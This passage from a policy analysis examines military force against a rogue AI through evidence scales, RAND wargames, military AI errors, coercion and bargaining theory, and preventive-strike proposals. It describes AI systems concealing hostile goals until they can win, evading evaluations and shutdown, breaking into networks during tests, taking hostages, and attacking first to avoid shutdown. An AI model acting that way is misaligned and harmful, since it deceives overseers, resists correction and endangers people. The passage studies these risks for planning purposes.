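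They then grade the evidence on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
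| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale with few ways to contain it |

By February 2026 all seven signs had appeared in experiments or real use, which by these definitions means level 2 or higher. A government would be unlikely to consider bombing before level 5, when corrections have already failed. Level 4 is therefore the time to prepare, though a crisis might skip that level.

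The scale measures only what people have seen, so it might not reveal the threat in time for a strike to work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls this problem the "treacherous turn". Suppose an AI has goals its developers would reject, and it understands that they can switch it off. While it is weak, rebelling would get it shut down or retrained, so it does better to cooperate, whatever its goals are. That changes only once it can expect to survive any human response, including a military strike. If it judges the moment correctly, its first visible attack comes when force can no longer stop it.

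Tests support parts of this argument. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect cases in which models changed their behavior when they detected an evaluation, hid their reasoning, or got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. But these cases don't show that a model could keep up a deception for years.

The main reply is that hiding for that long is difficult. Suppose an AI needs two years to become safe from a strike, and each month there is a 5% chance that somebody notices a slip. Its chance of staying hidden is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. If the monthly chance of detection is 1%, its chance of staying hidden rises to about 79%. Nobody knows the real monthly chance for an AI much cleverer than its monitors, and disagreements about the treacherous turn are largely about that number.

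An AI may also be unable to wait. Developers replace their models often, so a system that expects to be replaced might act early despite poor odds. Other systems might misjudge their strength or never try to hide. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face has a parallel at Anthropic, which disclosed in 2026 that its models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during tests (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually.

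The reply is convincing for weaker systems, and visible failures give people a chance to improve their controls before a stronger one arrives. These failures could also lead to false confidence, since developers who train away every fault they can see may be left with hidden ones. Force is most useful against an AI that is strong enough to do terrible damage but attacks too soon. It is reasonable to plan for that case without counting on it.

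### Blaming the right attacker

Even when an attack is obvious, it may be unclear who is behind it. This was the main difficulty in four crisis exercises that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025 and reported on that October. The exercises used a scenario called Robot Insurgency. About 50 people took part in all, playing the president's senior security advisers in two-hour sessions.

In the first half, a cyberattack had turned vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems against people in the United States, and similar attacks were reported worldwide. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents that no one controlled were responsible. The agents, whose goals were unknown, had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories.

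The players had to choose between confronting China and seeking its help. Terrorists were also possible culprits, and in that case the players wanted a broad coalition that ideally included China, Smith and colleagues report. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players toward more aggressive responses.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible and did not require accusing anyone. The players would have strengthened the defenses of military communications and essential services, isolated data centers that might be compromised, and prepared to disable dangerous robots.

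A rogue AI would benefit from making its attack look like China's, and a state could launch a cyberattack and blame it on a rogue AI. If other governments believed that state, they might share information with their attacker. American officials would therefore need evidence that convinced them and evidence they could show to China. Players in all four runs wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance for this kind of emergency.

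The exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of what they would do. Only about a third of the players were current or former government officials, and one session included just one official. In the second half, the organizers also told the players who the attacker was, so the exercises did not test whether anyone could find that out within a week. A week is also long enough for the AI in the earlier example, which doubles its number of sites every day, to grow from one site to 128.

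### What the players could not decide

In all four runs, once the players knew they faced a rogue AI, they wanted to attack it but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought the AI had already spread too far for any response to work.

They also couldn't say what to shut down. They doubted that the government could switch off robots and other connected machines on a large scale, and they didn't know which essential services were most at risk. Because they had nothing better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, which was never meant as a shutdown plan.

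The AI did not communicate, so the players had to guess at its motives. They wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate or an accident, and whether there was any way to talk to the AI. The answers would affect the use of force, because bombing might be the only way to stop an AI determined to kill people, but an AI doing harm because of a mistaken instruction might stop if someone corrected it.

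In two of the runs, some players wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. Players also asked for rules of engagement, which tell armed forces when they may use force and against what. Military lawyers have long experience with such rules for human enemies, but nobody had written any for software.

### Misleading the people who decide

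An AI can send a military after the wrong target without being hostile or even very capable. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes such a case. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military prepared to intercept it.

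Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) relays the account of CNN's four sources. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. By the time officials discovered the error, which one source said "almost started a war", aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship.

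Biddle, writing in The Intercept, argues that people who worry about rogue AI are neglecting this more immediate danger. Biddle is right that the chatbot was working under direct human supervision and that nothing suggests it had goals of its own. But the claim that the incident could have led to human extinction is exaggerated. US forces were planning to board a ship, not bomb one, and China could have responded in many ways short of nuclear war.

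The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of articles, because Biddle and Geo News both rely on CNN's anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three senior Democratic senators have asked for an investigation, but they released no further details of the operation.

If the account is accurate, a false finding passed from one analyst's chatbot to an airborne operation without anyone breaking into a military system, even though everyone involved presumably wanted the right answer. A rogue AI with influence over the tools analysts use could produce false findings on purpose and would take care to make them plausible.

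A rogue AI might do just as well by making officials doubt true information. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that people with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). A president who has seen several convincing fakes may hesitate over a genuine warning, and the AI would benefit from the delay.

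Trying to persuade officials directly would be riskier for the AI because, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out, a failed attempt may expose it. But the AI would only have to persuade them to wait for better evidence, which is sensible advice before almost any bombing.

### How far militaries already rely on AI

The more commanders depend on AI, the more opportunities a rogue system has to mislead them. The US military's main AI targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a single map, where AI models mark possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army unit of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting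 team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Maven had over 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS calculates from Palantir's growth claims that it now has about 80,000. Maven uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to search documents and suggest courses of action.

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, shows how fast the system can work. In the first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, according to White House figures that Klare (2026) cites in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A team of 20 checking the first day's targets without a break would have had about 29 minutes for each. There were probably more checkers than that, and planners had presumably chosen many of the targets before the war.

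Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Critics doubt that a human decision means much at this speed. Klare describes automation bias, in which people come to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, warns that militaries may sacrifice human consideration for speed as AI tools become routine. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, told Fortune that AI multiplies errors "by orders of magnitude" (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). His claim seems too strong for the evidence so far, which is mostly a few bad cases.

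The worst of those cases came on the first day of the war, when a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary US assessment, the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely to be the cause than new technology. Both explanations could be true, because software working from an outdated map can pass on its errors faster than people can catch them.

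Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Maven's early work, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But he also described targeting as a profession in decline, and said that as early as 2017 there were barely enough people to fill the jobs. A strike on a rogue AI would need even more careful checking than a strike on a military base, because bases and schools stay in place for years, while a model can move between data centers in hours without changing how the buildings look.

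The military's reliance on AI companies is another difficulty. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading language model on the military's classified networks, and Maven came to depend on it. In early 2026 the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon told its contractors to remove Claude from their military work. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and couldn't easily start using other models.

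If a rogue AI turned out to be a copy of a model that the military was using, commanders might have to remove part of their own targeting software during an emergency. They would now have more alternatives. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several other companies whose technology is going onto classified networks. Having more models makes any one of them easier to replace, but the military also has to watch more of them for signs of trouble.

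### Getting the order through

Nuclear orders are probably the hardest for an AI to block. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule that the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces to a policy adopted in 1948. If sensors detect an attack, the president holds an emergency conference with the defense secretary and military commanders. They can give advice but must then pass on and carry out the president's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

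The network that carries warnings to the president and orders to the forces consists of an estimated 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Some of the equipment is very old. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that relayed orders to missile crews. Old, specialized equipment with few outside connections is hard to reach from the internet, and because there are many separate systems, an order can get through in several ways.

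But age also makes equipment less reliable. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut launch crews in Wyoming off from 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. The government is replacing many of the old systems, and it will have to make sure the new software does not give an intruder more ways in.

The president's sources of information are much less isolated than the system that carries the launch order. Nuclear warning systems detect missiles and cannot detect a rogue AI, so evidence of one would have to come from technology companies, ordinary computer networks and intelligence analysts. An AI trying to prevent or cause a nuclear strike would have a better chance of corrupting that evidence than of breaking into the launch system.

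In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement, and the statements don't provide for inspections. Rules issued alongside the US National Security Memorandum 25 in 2024 forbade US agencies to use AI in ways that removed humans from critical steps in a nuclear decision. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, IANS reports.

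Even with such promises, a president who makes the decision personally may still rely on a summary that an AI got wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) proposes closer control of AI in "nuclear-adjacent systems", including independent reviews and records of what the software did. These measures would make a false report easier to trace, but perhaps not in the few minutes a president might have to decide.

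A government would be more likely to use conventional weapons against a data center, and those rely on newer and better-connected equipment. In December 2024, equipment trouble and human error led the cruiser USS Gettysburg to shoot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and fire at another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link that shares the positions of friendly forces was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's systems showed the jets as "unknown", and its crew wrongly believed that the link and the identification system were working. A rogue AI that deliberately caused similar trouble might stop a strike or send it to the wrong place.

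In one of the RAND runs, players realized they could not trust ordinary communications once the AI had spread through the world's networks. They wanted a separate, secure system, which a government would have to build and practice using beforehand. The system would also have to include the companies and foreign governments whose help that government needed, and each added user would make it harder to secure.

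### Faster authority or fewer mistakes

A president could guard against interference by authorizing certain commanders in advance to strike under set conditions without further approval. With this pre-delegated authority, they could act even if the AI had cut off the president or was flooding the White House with false reports.

Nuclear states have delegated launch authority before. In the 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach the president. The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, which would have let a small crew launch the country's missiles if its leaders were dead. Both arrangements made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by attacking the leadership, but they left the decision to people who might know very little about what was happening. American policy has since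 favored presidential control. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that this control is partly meant to stop rogue commanders and accidents from starting a nuclear war.

Acting quickly is dangerous because most alarms may be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a rogue AI in any year, a 90% chance that an alarm would detect it, and a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year without a rogue AI. Then the yearly chance of a true alarm is 0.9% and that of a false alarm is 9.9%, so 11 out of 12 alarms are false.

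Under one hypothetical policy, a commander strikes as soon as the alarm sounds. Under a second, officials first spend a day reviewing the evidence, and they approve 95% of strikes on real rogue AIs and 5% of mistaken strikes. The AI runs at one site when the alarm sounds and at two sites a day later, and a strike has a 90% chance of destroying each site.

| | Strike at once | Review for a day |
|---|---|---|
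| Chance of a mistaken strike each year | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Chance of stopping a real rogue AI after an alarm | 90% | 77% |

The review makes mistaken strikes 20 times rarer but lets some real rogue AIs escape. With these numbers, striking at once is the better policy only if failing to stop a rogue AI is at least 80 times as bad as a mistaken strike. If the yearly chance of a real rogue AI were 10% instead of 1%, that threshold would fall to about seven times.

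Someone who expects a rogue AI to kill everyone could easily accept the factor of 80 for a strike on an evacuated building at home, but much less easily for a strike on a target in China, where a mistake could start a nuclear war. The right amount of delay therefore depends on both where the data center is and how fast the AI is spreading. If the number of sites doubled every few hours, a day's review would use up nearly all the available time.

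A review also has to rely on evidence that the AI cannot alter. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and ground radar had detected nothing. Unlike Petrov, officials who checked an alarm about a rogue AI by asking another copy of the same model would have neither an independent second source nor a reason to distrust the first.

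Pre-delegation could even help the AI. If it learned which conditions allowed a commander to strike, it could try to create those conditions elsewhere and trick the military into bombing a rival system or the machines that defenders were using to hunt for it. If the rule is hard to override when communications fail, a strike the AI had provoked would also be hard to call off.

Advance authority is better suited to steps that people can reverse. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity already works this way. Governments could similarly authorize the operators of data centers and power grids to cut a suspect site's network links and electricity before investigating. A false alarm would then interrupt service for a few hours, although cutting off a site that hospitals rely on could still kill people.

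The argument for authorizing bombing in advance is weak unless the AI is spreading so fast that leaders have no time to decide. It is even weaker for a preventive strike on a human project, because training is slow enough for leaders to check the evidence, consult other governments and demand that the project stop.

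## Threats and hostages that could deter an attack

A rogue AI that could neither hide nor stop a missile might still survive by threatening so much harm that nobody would order an attack. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of a 1966 book on strategy by the economist Thomas Schelling, distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something regardless of what the other side wants, while coercion gets the other side to give way in order to avoid harm. Bombing a data center is brute force. An AI that threatened to cut off a city's water if anyone bombed it would be using coercion, and the threat would have worked only if nobody attacked.

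### Threats, protectors and dependence

An AI might claim to have an engineered pathogen, to control part of a power grid or to have seized weapons. The people it could harm would then be hostages, which Schelling calls "the power to hurt in its purest form". During the Korean War, North Korean and Chinese forces reportedly housed prisoners near likely targets to discourage bombing. An AI might not need to move anyone. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), points out that a data center inside a city already has civilians around it.

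An AI could also shelter behind a government or an armed faction that found it useful. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that everyone believes a country will defend its own territory, while a promise to fight abroad takes work to make convincing. So a nuclear state would need hardly any explicit threat to protect a data center on its own soil. A weak party can also tie a strong one to its defense. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island near the mainland. They could not easily have withdrawn under fire, so an attack would probably have forced the United States to help them. An AI that ran a country's air defenses might similarly tie that country to the AI's defense.

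Goldstein worries most about weak states, because they are prone to civil war and AI systems that revolted successfully in one could gain a state of their own. One remedy the paper gives is for other countries to commit in advance to intervene. An AI that relies on a state for protection also takes a risk, since that state can switch it off and other governments can offer the state a better deal. In a preventive strike on a human project, only the state behind the project can make threats, because no rogue AI exists yet to take hostages.

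Dependence on an AI protects it even if it makes no threats, because destroying a system that runs hospitals, banks and ports would harm the people who use them. Gruetzemacher uses "slow capture" for a years-long process in which organizations come to rely on AI and people lose the skills to manage without it. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude was a mild example.

A threat may be a bluff, and people can end a real one by finding and disarming the weapon behind it. Dependence on an AI can deter an attack even if the AI has no hostile intention, and it lasts until people have a working substitute. An AI could also deliberately encourage dependence by being so cheap and reliable that nobody keeps the old system running.

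### Would anyone believe the threat?

In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, the London police don't arrest a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives, because he carries a bomb and they believe he would set it off if they tried. Schelling uses the story to show that the ability to do harm protects a person only if others believe he would use it.

An AI could lose its advantage by proving that it can carry out a threat. If it released a sample of a pathogen, scientists could start on a vaccine and investigators would have something to trace. If it briefly shut down a power station, the operators could switch to manual control. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), describes a similar problem before Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's army chief thought his side had about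 a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining its war plan to convince them would have helped them defeat the plan.

Uncertainty about an AI's abilities can also help the AI. Those abilities are hard to measure, so Goldstein expects bluffs to work better than they do between states.

The will to carry out the threat is harder to establish. Once a strike has destroyed the AI, killing the hostages gains it nothing. Schelling makes the same point about nuclear retaliation, arguing that killing a hundred million people afterward does nothing to stop the original attack. One answer is to make retaliation automatic. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American diplomat that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically". Software could carry out such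 a threat more reliably than a politician because it need not reconsider.

But officials would have to believe that the automatic mechanism existed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states could reassure one another about powerful AI, lists verifying claims about AI systems among the unsolved technical problems. An automatic mechanism might also go off by accident, perhaps in an ordinary power cut, killing the AI's hostages and giving everyone a reason to attack.

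An AI's threat would be more believable if copies of it could survive an attack. Fearon notes that small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose because they want a reputation for being hard to conquer. A surviving copy might likewise carry out the threat to discourage the next strike. An AI confined to one building would lack this motive, because a successful strike would leave no copies to protect.

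An AI has to reveal itself to make a threat. An undetected AI would lose more than it gained by doing this, so explicit threats make most sense after discovery. The silent AI in the RAND exercises could not have deliberately coerced anyone, though the players might still have held back for fear of what it could do.

The AI must also convince people that they will be safe if they comply. Schelling argues that coercion fails when the two sides' interests are completely opposed, because the victim gains nothing by complying. If officials were sure that the AI meant to kill everyone, the threat would give them no reason not to attack.

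### When is a strike still worth it?

A simple inequality shows how the threat changes the decision. Striking is better than holding back when

s × p × T > C + q × H

Here s is the chance that the strike stops the AI, p is the chance of an AI takeover without a strike, and T is the loss from a takeover. C is the collateral damage. H is the harm the AI threatens, and q is how much the strike raises the chance of that harm.

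If nobody strikes, the expected loss from a takeover is p × T. A strike reduces it by s × p × T, to (1 − s) × p × T. The right side of the inequality is the loss the strike causes, including the added risk to the hostages. In the table, p is 0.3, T is 100, C is 5 and H is 40. All the numbers are illustrative, and the units of loss are arbitrary.

| Case | s | q | Benefit of striking | Cost of striking | Better choice |
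|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.2 | 15 | 13 | Strike |
| More believable threat | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | 17 | Hold |
| Less reliable strike | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12 | 13 | Hold |

A small change in belief can reverse the decision, so the AI can deter a strike without fully convincing officials that it has the weapon. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it has the weapon and, if it does, a 40% chance that a strike would make it use the weapon. Then q is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and they should strike. If a demonstration raises the 50% to 75%, q becomes 0.3, and they should not strike.

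Dependence on the AI counts toward C in the inequality, because the strike itself would cause the harm. If the economy's dependence raised C from 5 to 8 in the starting case, the cost would be 16 and holding would be better, even though the threat had not changed.

The answer also depends heavily on how bad a takeover would be. Someone who expects extinction might set T at 1,000, which raises the benefit of striking to 150. With that T, striking would be better even if the chance of a takeover were only 3%. But an AI might be able to threaten extinction too. If H is also 1,000, the expected harm from striking rises to 205 and holding is better.

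Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler rule, under which leaders use a destructive measure only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measure would do. The rule leaves out the chance of success. With no hostages and the numbers above, the expected damage from the AI is 30 and the strike would do only 5, so the rule would allow the strike. But if the strike had only a 10% chance of working, it would prevent an expected 3 in damage while doing 5.

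The inequality compares striking now with not striking at all, so it omits delay and gentler measures such as cutting the network. It also treats s and q as separate, although a strike that destroyed the AI might also destroy its means of hurting the hostages. An AI with many surviving copies would combine a low s with a high q. A failed strike could also raise p by wrecking the networks people need to fight back. Finally, the inequality totals the harm without regard to who suffers it, although a government might count its own citizens at full value and the people living around a foreign data center at much less.

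### Could the two sides make a deal?

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer. Fearon made this the central puzzle about war, and Goldstein applies it to conflict between people and AI. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original total to each side. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than fighting.

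The bargain becomes impossible if both sides are too confident. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of what is at stake from war, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Test scores are a poor guide to military strength, nobody has fought an AI before, and AI systems may analyze evidence differently from people. Officials who think of an AI as a tool may put their chance of victory at 100% and see nothing to negotiate.

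Even if the two sides agree on their odds of winning, each has to trust the other to keep the deal, which is harder when one side is getting stronger. An AI that was gaining power could offer generous terms today, but nothing would hold it to them once it could win. People might then prefer to fight while they still had good odds, and the AI, expecting this, might attack first. Fearon stresses that the problem is the rising side's inability to commit. If it could bind itself to moderate terms later, both sides would do better than by fighting.

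The most obvious deals would themselves shift the balance of power. If an AI accepted a reliable off switch or gave up its hostages, it would have little protection if people changed their minds. If people let it go on improving, even within limits, they would be in a weaker position at the next negotiation. Even survival could be divided, since an AI could run on fewer chips, at one inspected site or for a fixed period, but those terms would leave it helpless. This fits the political scientist Robert Powell's (2006) argument that disputes over things that seem indivisible are really problems of commitment.

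Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, recommends building ways to bind an AI to future terms while people can still halt its development, because a later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Mohseni also warns against a rule that halts every AI above a certain level of ability. Under such a rule, even a well-meaning system would gain by hiding its abilities, and people would lose the information they need to decide when to halt development.

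The two sides might agree to limit the fighting. Human enemies often recognize the same boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, and each side has civilians to lose. Goldstein doubts that an AI would have anything equivalent. One proposed substitute is a published "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of the AI's computers. That might restrain an AI that depended on a few large sites, but one with plenty of spare copies could accept the losses.

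Goldstein limits the case for bargaining to AI with roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger system would have no more need to negotiate with humans than a person has to negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Such a system would also have no need to threaten hostages, because human weapons would no longer endanger it.

### Would fear of shutdown make an AI strike first?

Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that writers on AI risk have focused on systems that do harm while pursuing a badly specified task, and have neglected the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat to its existence and attack them deliberately.

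Fearon illustrates the danger of surprise attack with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. In Fearon's model, no peace can hold if the advantage of attacking first exceeds the combined costs of fighting.

Suppose an AI in a single data center has a 40% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 5% chance if people do. Attacking first raises its chance by 35 percentage points. If each side would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, the combined loss is 20 points, which is less than the advantage of attacking first, so peace is unstable. Now suppose the AI has copies in many places and still has a 30% chance of winning if people attack first. The advantage of going first falls to 10 points, and peace can hold. Dispersal therefore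 gives an AI less reason to attack out of fear of being attacked first.

Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common between states. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, they did not think war was inevitable for that reason alone. But the comparison with states may understate the danger with an AI, because an AI at one site might not survive a surprise attack, whereas a state usually does.

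Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI with no aversion to harming people would gain by seizing control. The AI earns one unit of reward for each step it runs, and it values each step 1% less than the one before. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at every step, cooperating is worth about 50 units to it and escaping human control for good is worth 99, so it would accept a loss of up to about 49 units to take over. A very short-sighted AI would not try, because it would care too little about the future steps it might lose.

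The model assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, which greatly strengthens the AI's case for attacking. In a small extension where attempts can fail, if failure leaves the AI with nothing and attempting has no other downside, the AI should attack only if its chance of success exceeds the value of cooperating divided by 99.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed to justify an attack |
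|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

An AI that expects to be shut down soon should be willing to attack even if it is very unlikely to succeed. A government that shut down similar systems at random to deter it could therefore provoke an attack.

But in Saklakov's model the AI runs the same risk of shutdown however well it behaves, so the threat gives it no reason to behave. Schelling insists that a coercive threat must come with an assurance that compliance brings safety. If people shut the AI down only after misconduct, cooperation is worth 100 units to it and a takeover 99, so it has no reason to attack.

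Developers would struggle to give that assurance because they retire models for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when facing replacement. Storing the weights makes shutdown less final, which might reduce resistance from a system whose goal is to keep existing, but would do less with a system that has to keep running to achieve some other goal.

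### Weakening the threat and deterring the AI

People can make hostage-taking less effective by preparing for the threatened harm. In the case where q is 0.3, the expected harm from striking is 17, and holding is better. If better preparation cut the threatened harm from 40 to 30, the expected harm from striking would fall to 14, and striking would again be better. Reducing the collateral damage C has the same effect.

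Gruetzemacher argues that a country's ability to cope with the damage from a forceful response would also help deter an AI from trying to take control. Leaders may be unwilling to order measures that would devastate their own country, and an AI that knows this can discount the danger. It would have to take the threat more seriously if the country could cope. But a less damaging strike is also more tempting when the evidence is poor.

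Giving in may only postpone the loss. With q at 0.3, the expected loss is 30 if the government holds and 32 if it strikes, leaving aside any risk to the hostages that exists either way. Holding is slightly better, but it leaves the AI in place. Suppose that a year later the chance of a takeover has risen from 0.3 to 0.5 and the strike's chance of success has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. The benefit of striking is still 15 and the cost is still 17, so the government should hold again, even though its expected loss from holding has grown from 30 to 50.

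A government could give in to threats many times, each time for a good reason, and end up far worse off. Delay makes sense if people use it to find the weapon, move essential services to other systems or protect the hostages, but the AI will use the same time to copy itself and strengthen its position.

A government might instead announce that it will ignore all threats, much as some refuse to pay ransoms. An AI that believed this would have less reason to take hostages. But the government's promise would also be hard to believe, because once the AI held real hostages and an attack meant a harm of 17 against a benefit of 15, the government's leaders would have good reason to break their word.

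People can also threaten the AI. Schelling notes that a threat of damage cannot stop an unmanned vehicle, because nobody inside can be afraid. An AI might not fear pain or death either, but if it has goals, losing its hardware would prevent it from achieving them. Suppose an AI faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step and so needs a 51% chance of success to justify an attack. If people are ready to strike back, and this lowers its chance of success from 60% to 40%, cooperating becomes the better choice. For this to work, the AI has to expect retaliation only if it attacks. If a force seems ready to bomb it anyway, the AI has more reason to strike first.

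Human threats will probably lose their power as AI improves. Mohseni models two sources of human leverage: the share of output an AI would lose without human help, and the share people could destroy in a conflict. Roughly, an AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if these two shares together exceed the share of resources people need to stay that well off.

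Suppose people need 20% of all resources, the AI would lose 10% of its output without them, and they could destroy another 15%. Their leverage is 25%, enough to cover the 20% they need. If the AI's output then grows tenfold while the damage people can do stays the same, they could destroy only 1.5% of it. Their leverage falls to 11.5%, and it falls further if robots take over the work people still do.

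Mohseni assumes this decline without proving it. Better technology might also reduce the share of resources people need, or human weapons might improve along with AI. Still, Mohseni recommends preserving the ability to harm an AI's interests, because once it no longer needs human help, people will have no other leverage over it.

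## Proposals to use force before a dangerous system exists

If people lose their leverage over an AI as it improves, the best time to use force is before the AI exists. The opponent is then a group of people with a data center, who can respond to a warning by stopping. Several writers have discussed such preventive strikes since 2023. Some want to keep anyone from building superintelligence, while others mainly want to keep a rival from building it first.

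### A worldwide ban backed by airstrikes

Yudkowsky made his proposal in an essay for *Time* in March 2023. He believed that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like the conditions of the time, everyone on Earth would die, so he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

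Two of Yudkowsky's remarks about force drew the most attention. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

Many readers took this as a call for nuclear attacks on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky soon explained on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He argued that the allies should announce well in advance what they would attack, because uncertainty about what states would fight over had helped start both world wars. He also distinguished lawful force, which ultimately backs every law and treaty, from violence by individuals.

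*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an example in which the United States, Britain, China and Russia have agreed to stop, but another nuclear power thinks the danger is nonsense and starts building a large AI data center. The allies would tell that country they were afraid for their lives, ask it not to build, and invite it to join the treaty on equal terms. If it went ahead, they would use cyberattacks, sabotage or conventional airstrikes, even if it threatened to respond with nuclear weapons.

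Critics called this nuclear blackmail and argued that it would fail. If China threatened to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States closed OpenAI within six months, American leaders would almost certainly refuse, since giving in would invite more ultimatums. They would probably speed up their AI projects and move them somewhere harder to hit. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

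Yudkowsky's proposal differs from that example because most of the great powers would issue the ultimatum together, and they would have given up the same technology themselves. A country that thought their fears were foolish would still have a reason to yield if it was sure they would act on them. But critics argue that a world this frightened and united would have better tools than bombs, such as cutting off the country's chips, money and internet connections. This seems right because so few companies make advanced AI chips, and airstrikes would matter mainly against a state that already had a large stockpile of chips or its own factories to make them.

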